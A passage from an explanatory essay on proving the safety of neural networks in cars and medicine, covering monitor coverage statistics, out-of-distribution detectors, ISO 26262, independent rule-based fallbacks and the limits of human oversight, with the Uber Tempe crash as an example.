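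To reduce undetected faults to one in a million, the monitor would need a coverage of 99.9 per cent. To demonstrate this coverage with 95 per cent confidence, the developer would need about 3,000 independent faults, and the monitor would have to detect all of them. At one fault per 1,000 pedestrians, collecting that many faults would require testing the network on about three million pedestrians. Demonstrating the one-in-a-million rate directly would require the same number, so adding a monitor can make the system safer without making its safety easier to prove by ordinary testing.

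Developers can collect faults faster by simulating fog or altering images, but the measured coverage then applies only to the faults they provoked. Coverage measured on unfamiliar images in general isn't enough either, because a monitor that relies on the same features as the network may miss the very inputs on which the network fails.

For hardware, ISO 26262 classes 99 per cent diagnostic coverage as high. The detectors tested on photographs caught far less. With a threshold that rejected 5 per cent of familiar images, the best method that Kristiadi and colleagues tried on a CIFAR-100 network caught only 37 per cent of unfamiliar ones. That threshold would also be impractical in a car, because at ten images a second it would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. Uber delayed braking and Ford ignored some stationary objects because of concern about false alarms, so manufacturers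 may also suppress warnings from a monitor that raises too many.

### What makes a useful fallback

A second network trained on the same data is a weak fallback, because it may fail on the same inputs. EASA warns applicants who duplicate a function to check that the two versions' errors are uncorrelated. The same concern applies to deep ensembles, since their members can learn the same shortcut or share a gap in the training data.

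A simpler system with different sensors is more likely to be independent. In Tempe, a conventional program could have used the lidar's distance measurements to detect a solid object moving into the car's path, and engineers could have traced and tested its rules in the usual way. ISO 26262 allows developers to divide a safety requirement between sufficiently independent parts, so most of the safety evidence could come from such a program while the network handled normal driving. This works only when the simpler part can prevent the harm by itself. It would not work for detecting subtle tumours, because no short set of rules can recognise one that the network misses.

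The fallback is often a person, whose reliability also has to be tested. Uber's operator was distracted before the crash, and clinicians often failed to overrule a biased model. EASA (2026) acknowledges that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks whether the person's role is realistic in both normal and abnormal conditions. For a driver, that includes having enough time to look up, understand the warning and brake.
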